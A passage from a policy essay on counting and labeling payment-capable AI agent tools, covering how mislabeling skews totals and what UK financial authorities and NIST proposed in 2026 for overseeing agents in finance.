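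This correction works only while the error rates hold steady. If a payment label brought inspections, some developers would relabel their tools to avoid them, and the count could fall even as payment tools spread. The authority would therefore have to repeat its checks regularly. It could start with the 26 servers that dominate downloads, but dangerous financial tools may be among the thousands that few people install. A corrected total also doesn't identify the mislabeled servers, so it wouldn't help with a recall. Developers could also stay out of the count by leaving their tools undescribed. In one of Stein's examples for the model, a server with almost no documentation gets level 0 on the assumption that it isn't for payments.

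### What authorities proposed in 2026

UK financial authorities have asked for closer monitoring of agents, though their proposals focus more on the agents and the firms that run them than on tools. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. Breeden's letter of April 1 says the Bank is also working with the AI Security Institute to understand the risks advanced agents pose to financial stability. By November, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) was citing recent incidents as evidence that agents are hard to control.

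The FCA plans a framework for agents in finance that will cover their identity, the authority people delegate to them, accountability and the execution of transactions, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The regulator also published guidance in November. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that some agent products may need authorization at launch, while others may come under regulation as they change. A payment label with a version history could help identify products that come under regulation later. If an update let a budgeting connector make transfers instead of only showing bank balances, its label would change from level 1 to level 3, and the developer and the FCA would know to check whether it now needs authorization.

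NIST's work in the United States is closer to a labeling standard, but it dates from August 2025 and proposes a vocabulary rather than a registry. Stein adapted the categories of reading, reasoning and acting from that vocabulary. NIST encouraged organizations to adapt its categories to their needs, which suits a company assessing its own agents, but authorities would need to agree on definitions before they could combine their counts.

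Business Quarter reports that financial institutions will also need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. If they recorded the tool's identifier and version as well, investigators could connect a disputed payment to other incidents involving the same tool, even if it was a private tool that public counts omit.
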